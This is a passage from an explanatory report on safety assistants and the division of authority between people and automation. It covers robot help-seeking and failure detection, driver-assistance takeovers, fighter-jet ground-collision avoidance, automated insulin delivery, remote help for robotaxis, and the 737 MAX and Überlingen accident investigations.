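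The models also had to name the last moment at which a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and was within half a second of the human judgement in 56% of the videos. The pallet truck travels 1.5 metres in 0.75 seconds, which is the entire distance it needs to stop when the assistant brakes. If the assistant judged the last moment to be 0.75 seconds later than it was, the truck would hit the pedestrian without braking. The model also had a recording of the whole event, whereas a live assistant has to judge before it knows how the event ends.

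In a typical image test, each robot arm can carry 10 kilograms, objects from 10 to 20 kilograms need both arms, and the robot cannot lift anything heavier. The model has to point to the objects the robot may lift, and pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. The models violated the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models most often had problems with the shape and type of the gripper. When asked where a simple clamp could hold an object without letting it rotate out, all three leading models chose an unsafe place.

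More reasoning before answering reduced the violations, especially in small models, but it also slows them down, and small models are attractive for live use because they are fast. Training may be a better remedy. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini model for robots on only 200 examples, after which it violated fewer limits than any of the other models and used half as much reasoning as before. For checking a load against the maximum, a scale in the truck's forks is more reliable than any judgement from a picture.

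### Calibrating when to ask for help

A model that errs this often would be more useful if it could detect when it might be wrong. Its confidence is unreliable, because a model can assign 90% confidence to answers that are right only half the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, corrects for this by checking the model's confidence against situations where the right answer is known.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, has the model propose four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth, and reads the model's confidence in each. It keeps every option above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person.

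Suppose an engineer wants a threshold for the pallet truck's assistant that keeps the right action among the options 95% of the time. The engineer records 99 situations in the warehouse, notes the right action in each, and calculates

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the right action

A high score means that the model had low confidence in the right action. The engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 95th, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that score is 0.8, the assistant keeps every action with at least 20% confidence.

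A worker tells the truck to take a pallet "to the bay". If the model has 55% confidence in bay A, 35% in bay B and less than 20% in anything else, two actions remain, so the truck asks which bay the worker means. If the model has 90% confidence in bay A, the truck goes there.

The 95% figure assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the right action is above the threshold. This holds even if the model judges its own confidence badly, but a worse model gets a lower threshold, so it keeps more options and asks more often.

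Ren and colleagues tested a kitchen robot that could ask for help with ambiguous instructions, such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave when one of two bowls was metal. They aimed for a correct plan in 85% of cases. With Google's PaLM 2, the robot's plan was correct in 62% of cases without help and 87% with help, which it requested in 67% of cases. With the weaker GPT-3.5, tested without the physical robot, plans were also correct in 87% of cases, but the system asked for help in 86%. The robot with PaLM 2 completed only 76% of its tasks, because the 85% target covers the choice of action and not whether the arm can carry it out.

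The 95% figure also doesn't apply separately to the situations where the assistant acts alone. Suppose it asks in 60 situations out of 100 and acts alone in 40. In about five of the 100, the options don't include the right action. If all five are among the 40, the assistant is wrong in one in eight of the situations where it acts alone.

### How a new site breaks the guarantee

The 95% is an average over situations like those the engineer recorded, and the rate can be much lower in some kinds of situation. Suppose 90% of the recorded situations were in open aisles, where the right action is among the options 99% of the time, and 10% were at blind crossings, where it is among them only 59% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%.

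The company then moves the truck to an older building where half of the situations are at blind crossings. The average falls to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 59% = 79%, so the right action is missing four times as often as before, even though the model, the threshold and the difficulty of each kind of situation have not changed. If the new building also has something the old one lacked, such as plastic curtains across the aisles, the old recordings provide no evidence of how well the assistant will handle it.

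The engineer can recalibrate at the new site, which need not take long. Ren and colleagues labeled 400 single decisions in about an hour and a half. A separate threshold for blind crossings would be safer still, because even at the old site the average hid the assistant's poor performance at these crossings. But dangerous situations are rare, and setting a threshold with a 95% guarantee requires at least 19 examples.

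### Detecting that a robot is failing

The same method can alert a robot's operator when a task is going wrong. Such detectors are important because learned controllers still fail often. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested three vision-language-action models on long simulated tasks, with 500 runs per model. The models succeeded in 81.4%, 61.4% and 53.8% of their runs.

A failure detector scores how abnormal each moment of a run looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using only successful runs, because failures are scarce and varied. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover how many failures the detector catches. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a detector that reads a controller's internal signals, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) both give this kind of guarantee.

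Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a failure detector for surgical robots. It learns from successful demonstrations what the camera should show shortly after each movement, and scores how far the actual image departs from that. They tested it on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot. The tasks included picking up a needle and pulling back artificial tissue. For each task, they calibrated the detector on 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them, since (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19.

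The results came from 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones:

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New detector, camera on the robot's wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| New detector, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Earlier detector that judges single images, wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three controllers | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General vision-language model, wrist camera | 17.8% | 16.2% |

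The new detector's performance depended heavily on where the camera was. A hospital with only a fixed camera would miss more than half of these failures, though the false-alarm guarantee would still hold.

The researchers caused 230 of the failures, for example by opening the gripper or putting blood on the image. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. The second figure is probably a better guide to how it would perform in practice. The 2.5% false-alarm rate comes from two false alarms in 80 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. Even at 2.5%, if a robot fails in one run out of 100, false alarms would outnumber correct alarms by more than two to one.

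The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.44 seconds for a dropped needle and 3.44 seconds for a run that started from an unusual position. A one-second delay may be short enough when the robot has dropped its needle, but it is too long when the robot is pushing the needle into an artery.

Engineers train many of these detectors by labeling a whole run as a failure, including the minutes when everything was still normal. Ma and colleagues show that the resulting alarms can come too early or too late. In their method, people mark the moment of failure in the runs where the detector is least certain. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector is fast but useless if it raises the alarm immediately in every run.

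All of these guarantees depend on new runs resembling the calibration runs, a condition that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states explicitly. Some detectors also omit a small correction for having few calibration runs. With 30 runs, this can raise the false-alarm rate from the promised 5% to 6.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a detector that omits the correction, so it calls the detector's error level approximate.

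### Users who do not answer back

People in a recording cannot respond to what the assistant says. The builder of the toy car would have left the excavator arm on backwards even if DuplexOmni had pointed out the mistake. A builder using the assistant live might have fixed it, misheard, or taken the wrong part off. A recording also cannot show whether someone would follow the advice about the man in the bathroom, although people often follow wrong guidance.

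KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If a robot asks in two-thirds of cases and the person picks the wrong option one time in ten, nearly 7 more cases in 100 go wrong. People probably make this mistake more often when they are tired, and answering a robot's questions all day adds to their fatigue. None of these tests covers a user's full shift, so they cannot measure how many questions or false alarms a worker will tolerate before approving everything or switching the assistant off.

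The scores also barely reflect how serious the consequences are. In Omni-Life, an assistant scores as much for reporting that three cats have their food as for warning someone about an open manhole. A company choosing an assistant for its pallet trucks would need to score dangerous moments separately and test far more of them than the 68 preventive interventions in Omni-Life.

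## Data from systems in everyday use

Some dangerous moments are too rare to test, but they do occur when thousands of people use an assistant every day. Four kinds of system already in use divide authority in different ways:

| System | Who can override whom | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that steer and control speed under supervision | The driver can override the assistant at any time | The driver's attention |
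| Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft | The assistant overrides the pilot, who can cancel the recovery | The assistant acts only at the last moment |
| Automated insulin delivery | The user can add a dose or switch the automation off | Dose caps and a return to manual mode |
| Driverless taxis with remote helpers | The car can reject advice, but some helpers can also drive it | Speed caps on remote driving |

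### Takeovers on ordinary roads

ADAS-TO, a dataset that Wang and Zhou presented in November 2026, contains 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from systems that steer and control speed. The clips come from 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each lasts 20 seconds and is centered on the moment the assistance switched off. About two-thirds show the manufacturer's own system, and the rest show openpilot, software that owners add to their cars.

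Most of the takeovers were routine, such as when a driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou set these aside and studied 6,206 in which the car continued in its lane or behind another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the assistance was still on. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, partly because pressing the brake switches many of these systems off. But the order of events shows why takeover times from simulators are hard to apply here. Those times are measured from a takeover request, and many of these drivers decided for themselves when to act.

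Wang and Zhou measured the safety margin as the time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the smallest margin in the next five seconds was lower than the smallest in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average margin reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

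This does not mean the drivers made things worse. Suppose that at the handover the gap is 20 metres and closing at 4 metres per second, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. If nobody brakes for another second, the time to collision falls to 4 seconds. It would start to rise at the handover only if the car slowed by at least 0.8 m/s² more than the car ahead. Drivers take time to brake that hard, so a smaller margin just after the handover is expected. The data also cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. They are still a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking ready throughout the handover.

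Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 43% of them, the car was rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those cases, the recorded data on the vehicle ahead were missing, late or inconsistent with the video. These may have been silent failures, though the recordings don't show which part of the system was at fault.

Every clip in ADAS-TO shows a takeover, so the dataset would not include drivers who should have taken over but waited for the car to act, like those who hit the garbage bag on the Swedish test track.

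### Whether supervised automation prevents crashes

Crash and insurance records include cases where drivers should have taken over from the system but didn't. In an early analysis of these records, HLDI (2019), a research institute funded by US insurers, concluded that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. ProPILOT Assist combines lane-centring with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Five years later, HLDI's sister organisation IIHS (2024) found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes, and its president described them as a convenience, like power windows.

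According to CleanTechnica (2024), Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. In a separate study of crash records, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on motorways and similar roads, but also on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom have switched it on.

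An assistant that is off cannot prevent a crash, so something else about these cars or their buyers probably explains much of the difference. AutoInformed reports headlights as one possible explanation, since the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant benefit beyond that of a simpler system that intervenes when the car is about to leave its lane.

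The evidence for assistants that act only in emergencies is better. In 2017 Cicchino found that cars with a collision warning ran into the car ahead 27% less often than similar cars without one, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. This fits Inagaki and Sheridan's argument that automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning. It also suggests that everyday steering and speed control add little to safety.

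### What drivers think their job is

One reason may be that some drivers stop supervising. In 2022 IIHS published a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, all of which require constant supervision. 53% of Super Cruise (General Motors) users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Autopilot (Tesla) users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. The survey doesn't show whether the systems caused these differences, since someone who wants a car that drives itself may choose a Tesla for that reason. It also doesn't show whether the drivers who said they were comfortable actually look away from the road.

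Many cars now check whether the driver is paying attention, but drivers adapt to the checks. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with the system on and triggering 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Fewer warnings escalated as the weeks passed, apparently because the drivers had learned to respond to the first one. A driver may nudge the wheel to silence a warning and then go straight back to a phone.

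UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets rules for these checks in countries that apply it. The driver must be able to override the system at any time. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, and must prompt a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds to look back at the road. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must strengthen its warnings and eventually stop. Manufacturers must lock out drivers who repeatedly don't pay attention, and must not mislead customers about what the system can do.

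A car at 130 km/h travels 181 metres in the five seconds before the first warning is due. The drivers on the Swedish test track had about 3 seconds to avoid the obstacle, so a driver who looked away just as it appeared could have hit it without breaking any rule about attention. A shorter limit would catch more of these cases but would also produce many needless warnings for drivers reading a road sign or checking a mirror.

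### A last-moment recovery for pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has authority that a driving assistant lacks. It protects pilots of F-16 fighters, and later F-35s, from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. They can happen when the pilot is concentrating on a target, has lost track of which way is up, or has passed out in a hard turn.

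The system works like the last-resort filter on the pallet truck. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it recovered now and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second needs about 210 metres of height to pull up. A pilot who takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and react loses another 190 metres first. So between about 400 and 210 metres above the ground, only the automatic system can save the aircraft. The system has to act earlier than these figures suggest, because they leave out the time needed to roll upright and the safety margin.

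Acting so late makes needless recoveries very rare but gives up some safety. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a needless recovery could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire, so pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them this way. The pilot can also stop a recovery by holding a switch on the control stick, for example if the map is wrong.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because it includes a later case. According to Air Force Magazine, one of the first saves came during a steep strafing attack, when the system acted "at the very last possible second". Thuloweit describes another case in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*,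 in which no warning could have helped the pilot, a trainee who had lost consciousness from the forces of a turn.

These counts are more convincing than most claims about lives saved. The system intervenes only when a pilot could hardly recover, which makes it acceptable to pilots. This late timing also lets investigators use the recorded flight path to work out whether the aircraft would have hit the ground, without a comparison group of pilots flying without the system.

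But a count of saves doesn't measure failures. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. To check that figure, outsiders would need to know how many equipped aircraft crashed anyway, how often the system pulled up needlessly, and how often a pilot cancelled a necessary recovery. The last number would also help them judge whether the override does more good than harm.

### Insulin delivery, where errors take longer to do harm

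People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin to control their blood sugar. Too little insulin can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and too much can cause a coma. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. Most systems still need the user to report meals.

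The user can usually add a dose, pause the insulin pump or switch the automation off. The algorithm can raise, lower or stop the background flow. Neither can remove insulin that is already in the body, so the remedy for too much is to eat sugar. There is often time to do this because insulin takes effect over minutes and hours, but someone who sleeps through the alarm can't do it.

Caps on automatic doses limit the harm a wrong reading can do. Tandem's Control-IQ system, for example, can give an automatic correction dose at most once an hour, and gives only 60% of the amount it calculates. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the target is 110, and the sensor reads 250 when the true level is 180. A full correction would be 2.8 units, which would lower the true level to 40, low enough to cause confusion or a seizure. At 60%, the dose is about 1.7 units and the level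 falls to 96, which is healthy. If the true level had been 120, even the reduced dose would have lowered it to 36 unless the pump also cut the background flow of insulin in time.

Another safeguard is a return to manual mode. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first such system on the US market, makes this switch if it loses reliable sensor readings or has been delivering its maximum or minimum amount of insulin for too long. For some problems, the pump first switches to a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes. This is sound engineering, but frequent interruptions may wear people out. In 2020 Cari Berget and colleagues reported on 92 young people who started using the system. Their time in automatic mode fell from about 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth, and 30% stopped using it altogether within those six months.

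Unlike the other three systems, automated insulin delivery has been through randomised trials in patients' daily lives. In 2019 Sue Brown and colleagues followed 168 people for six months. Those using the Control-IQ algorithm increased their time in the healthy glucose range from 61% to 71%, while those with a pump and sensor but no such algorithm stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person using Control-IQ had ketoacidosis because the equipment that carries insulin from the pump into the body failed.

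In 2021 Marc Breton and Boris Kovatchev found a similar improvement, from 64% to 74%, among more than 9,000 users who had uploaded a year of data. The trial makes this finding credible, but the finding would be weaker evidence on its own, because people who gave up on the system within the year would not have had a year of data to upload.

Rare harms show up only in much larger groups. In 2025 Beate Karges and colleagues compared nearly 14,000 people aged 2 to 20 in a diabetes registry covering Germany and three neighbouring countries:

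| Events per 100 patient-years | With automated delivery | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Coma from low glucose | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 |

Patients using the automated systems thus had one fewer coma per 345 patient-years but one more case of ketoacidosis per 128. The extra ketoacidosis may occur because an algorithm cannot overcome a blocked tube by ordering more insulin, and a user who trusts the algorithm may take longer to check the tube. Doctors may also have given the systems more often to patients who were already at higher risk. A registry cannot fully separate these explanations, but the 2019 trial was far too small to detect such a difference.

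Recalls of insulin pump apps have revealed failures outside the dosing algorithm. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump stopped delivering insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration reported 224 injuries. In 2023 Insulet corrected an Android app for its Omnipod 5 pump that could lose the decimal point if the user typed it first, so a dose of .5 units became 5, which a cap of 10 units would not have blocked.

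In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors could give falsely low readings. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly connected to the problem. Many of the people affected may have been dosing themselves by hand. But an insulin-dosing algorithm that received these readings would withhold insulin the user needed, and it would give no warning because withholding insulin is the correct response to a low reading.

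### Advising a driverless taxi and driving one

A driverless taxi drives itself, and a person elsewhere helps when it gets stuck. Engineers distinguish remote assistance, in which the helper gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which the helper steers and brakes. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such helpers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its helpers can only advise and that a truck acts on their suggestions only when it can do so safely. If no helper responds, the truck is designed to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling off the road.

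Waymo's reply describes a similar division for its taxis. The car sends a question or a request for a path around an obstacle, keeps driving while it waits, and can reject the answer. The one exception is a tool that lets a specially trained helper move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph, which Waymo had never used outside training.

Tesla goes further by letting helpers drive a car directly as a last resort, according to its letter to Markey. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. If signals take 0.3 seconds to travel to the helper and back, and the helper needs 1.5 seconds to react, a car moving at 10 mph covers 8 metres before it starts to brake, compared with 1.6 metres at 2 mph. A helper with a poor view could therefore easily hit something nearby.

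Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes of Tesla robotaxis under remote control, based on reports to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The remote drivers hit a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barricade at 9 mph and a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Motorhead had counted five such crashes by November 2026 (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over.

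The speed cap seems to have limited the damage, but it did not prevent the crashes. Crash reports only cover collisions, so every remote intervention in them ended in one, though Electrek finds this telling. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how dangerous remote driving is without the number of rescues that went well.

### When advice decides what the car does

A remote helper's advice can decide what a self-driving car does even when the car formally has final authority. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo taxi correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It then sent a remote helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered no, and the taxi drove past the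 bus. Five other vehicles also passed illegally, and nobody was hurt.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The problem may be hard to avoid, because a car asks for help when its judgement is uncertain, which is also when it has the least reason to reject the answer. Letting the car refuse advice works best when the advice is obviously wrong, such as a path that would hit a cyclist.

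Waiting another minute behind a school bus does almost no harm, but passing it could kill a child. The rule for emergency stops therefore suggests that the car should have needed much stronger evidence than a single "no" before moving, such as a second helper's agreement or clear images of the stop arms folding in.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman says that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its helper are safe together. "Driver" is a loose term for the Austin helper, since the car chose when and how to move. But Koopman is right that testing the car alone would not have exposed this error. The helper was in Michigan, so the error cannot have resulted from the distance to Waymo's helpers in the Philippines, which Markey's office criticises.

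### How often the cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a helper answers.

The number of remote helpers limits how often Waymo's cars can receive help. According to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance*, about 70 helpers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over 4 million miles a week. If all 70 worked without a pause, they could spend at most 10.6 seconds on each mile. If an answer takes 30 seconds, they could give at most one answer per 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower, but it could still be as high as the rate at Cruise, a former competitor, which said in 2023 that its cars received help every four to five miles.

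Markey's office found that the average one-way signal delay ranged from 80 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that answered. Tesla and Aurora gave no figure. A delay of a few tenths of a second hardly matters for advice to a stopped car but matters much more for remote driving, which makes Tesla's missing figure more serious. Markey planned a bill to set standards for delays, qualifications and reporting.

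Waymo does publish its crash record. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that over more than 270 million miles, the company counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. This figure covers the car and its helpers together, which is what Koopman asks for. But Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so earlier versions drove many of those miles.

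A good average can also hide a particular weakness, as it did for the truck at blind crossings. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that three cars had driven into a closed construction zone and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had already led to a restriction and a recall in the spring. The cars injured nobody in the November incidents, so injury statistics would not have included them. The regulator has not said whether remote helpers contributed.

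### Comparing like with like

Drivers choose when to switch an assistant on, and this can make a useless assistant seem to improve safety. Suppose the pallet truck's assistant has no effect on safety, and trucks have one collision per 10,000 hours in open aisles and ten at crossings. If 90% of the hours with the assistant on are in open aisles and 10% are at crossings, the collision rate with it on is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per 10,000 hours. If the hours without it are split equally between aisles and crossings, the rate is 5.5, so driving with the assistant looks nearly three times as safe as driving without it.

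The mix of roads can also change over time. Motorhead reports that crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas using driver assistance rose by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Tesla's customers also drove many more miles with the assistant, and the share of those miles off the highway grew from 36% to 42%. The overall crash rate could therefore rise even if the assistant had become no worse on either kind of road. For a fair assessment, Tesla would have to publish crashes and miles for each kind of road and compare them with figures for similar cars on the same roads.

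The way crashes are counted also affects who gets blamed after a handover. NHTSA requires a report on certain serious crashes if the assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, while Tesla's own statistics use a 5-second window. In ADAS-TO, about a quarter of the conflicts in which the gap was closing were still unresolved 5 seconds after the handover. With a short window, a crash that began with the assistant's late braking could therefore be blamed on the driver.

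Most errors never appear in crash reports because someone corrects them in time. UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform on the road and report safety problems to the authorities, which could reveal more of these errors. But the authorities do not have to publish the reports, so outside researchers still depend largely on volunteers like the drivers in ADAS-TO. These volunteers are probably more interested in the technology than most people who buy a car with it.

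## Accident investigations

When people die because nobody corrected an error in time, official investigators can examine flight recorders, software logs and wreckage that outside researchers rarely see. The investigators write their reports to prevent future accidents, and usually leave questions of blame to the courts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people. On each aircraft, a faulty sensor activated the same software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only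 one at a time. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) covers the first crash, Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it with a switch on the control wheel. About five seconds after the captain released the switch, MCAS started again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived.

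A full MCAS command moved the tail by 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. If a pilot reverses only 80% of each command, half a degree remains each time. After five commands, the aircraft is as far out of trim as if the pilot had ignored one full command.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew about MCAS from the first crash. Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 2019 gives these times:

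| Local time | Event | Who could move the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8:38:44 | The left sensor fails just after take-off | The pilots |
| 8:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | MCAS, until a pilot uses the switch |
| 8:40:20 | After a brief correction by the pilots, MCAS acts again | MCAS, until a pilot uses the switch |
| 8:40:35 | The first officer suggests cutting power to the tail's motor, and the captain agrees | The pilots, by turning a wheel by hand |
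| 8:41:54 | The first officer reports that turning the wheel does not work | In practice, nobody |
| 8:43:11 | The motor has power again, and the pilots briefly raise the nose | The pilots |
| 8:43:20 | MCAS pushes the nose down for five seconds | MCAS |
| 8:43:44 | The recording ends | |

The pilots cut the power 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail probably made the wheel too hard to turn, leaving the crew unable to use the final authority they formally had throughout.

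Boeing had assumed, following guidance from the US aviation regulator, that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that this assumption was wrong when MCAS acted repeatedly, and that the crew did not understand the problem or know how to solve it. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption because, according to a later congressional inquiry, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic.

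As Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* notes, Boeing then redesigned how the sensors work with the software. The US regulator approved the new version in November 2020, after a grounding of 20 months. It differs from the old one in three ways:

- MCAS compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The difference was about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one.
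- It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, so small remainders cannot build up.
- It can never move the tail so far that a pilot cannot raise the nose by pulling on the control column.

Comparing two sensors shows whether they disagree, but not which one is right. Switching MCAS off when they disagree is still a sound fallback, because a 737 rarely needs it. The limit on MCAS's force may matter even more, because a pilot can now overcome the system without first working out what is pushing the nose down. Pilots must also practise for such failures in a simulator before flying the aircraft.

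### Opposite orders over Überlingen

In the 737 MAX accidents, the pilots struggled to counteract an automated system that was acting wrongly. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller and an automated collision-avoidance system had given conflicting instructions, each of which would have worked on its own.

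Both aircraft had TCAS, which detects other aircraft and, when a collision is close, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | An air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
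| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb; the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |
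| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

For the last 36 seconds, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

Several safeguards had already failed. Technicians' work on the control centre's computers had disabled an on-screen alert that would have appeared two and a half minutes before the collision, and the controller did not know it was off. The main telephone line was also off and the backup was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger about two minutes ahead could not get through. The second controller on the night shift was resting, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was covering two workstations and dealing with a late arrival at another airport.

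The BFU concluded that the controller's order, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS orders should also have prevented it if both crews had obeyed them, so the danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS.

Suppose a controller tells aircraft A to descend and leaves B level, while TCAS tells A to climb and B to descend. The aircraft miss each other if both crews follow the controller or both follow TCAS. They also miss if A climbs and B stays level. They are in danger only if A follows the controller and B follows TCAS. If each crew independently follows TCAS with probability q, the probability of this is

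q × (1 − q)

In some conflicts, a controller tells one aircraft to descend and gives the other no instruction, while TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, tells the first to climb and the second to descend. If crews choose independently which source to follow, the chance that both aircraft descend is 25% when crews are evenly divided, 9% when nine in ten follow TCAS, and zero when everyone follows the same source. Even if the controller were right 99% of the time and TCAS only 98%, a rule that everyone follows TCAS would fail in 2% of cases, compared with 9% when one crew in ten follows the controller. A clear rule can therefore matter more than choosing the source that is more often right.

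In 2002 the rules were unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. Under training guidance from 1997, quoted in a letter from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority, and BFU found the international regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a near miss in Japan that had served as a warning 17 months earlier, when a trainee controller contradicted TCAS while handling two aircraft with 677 people on board.

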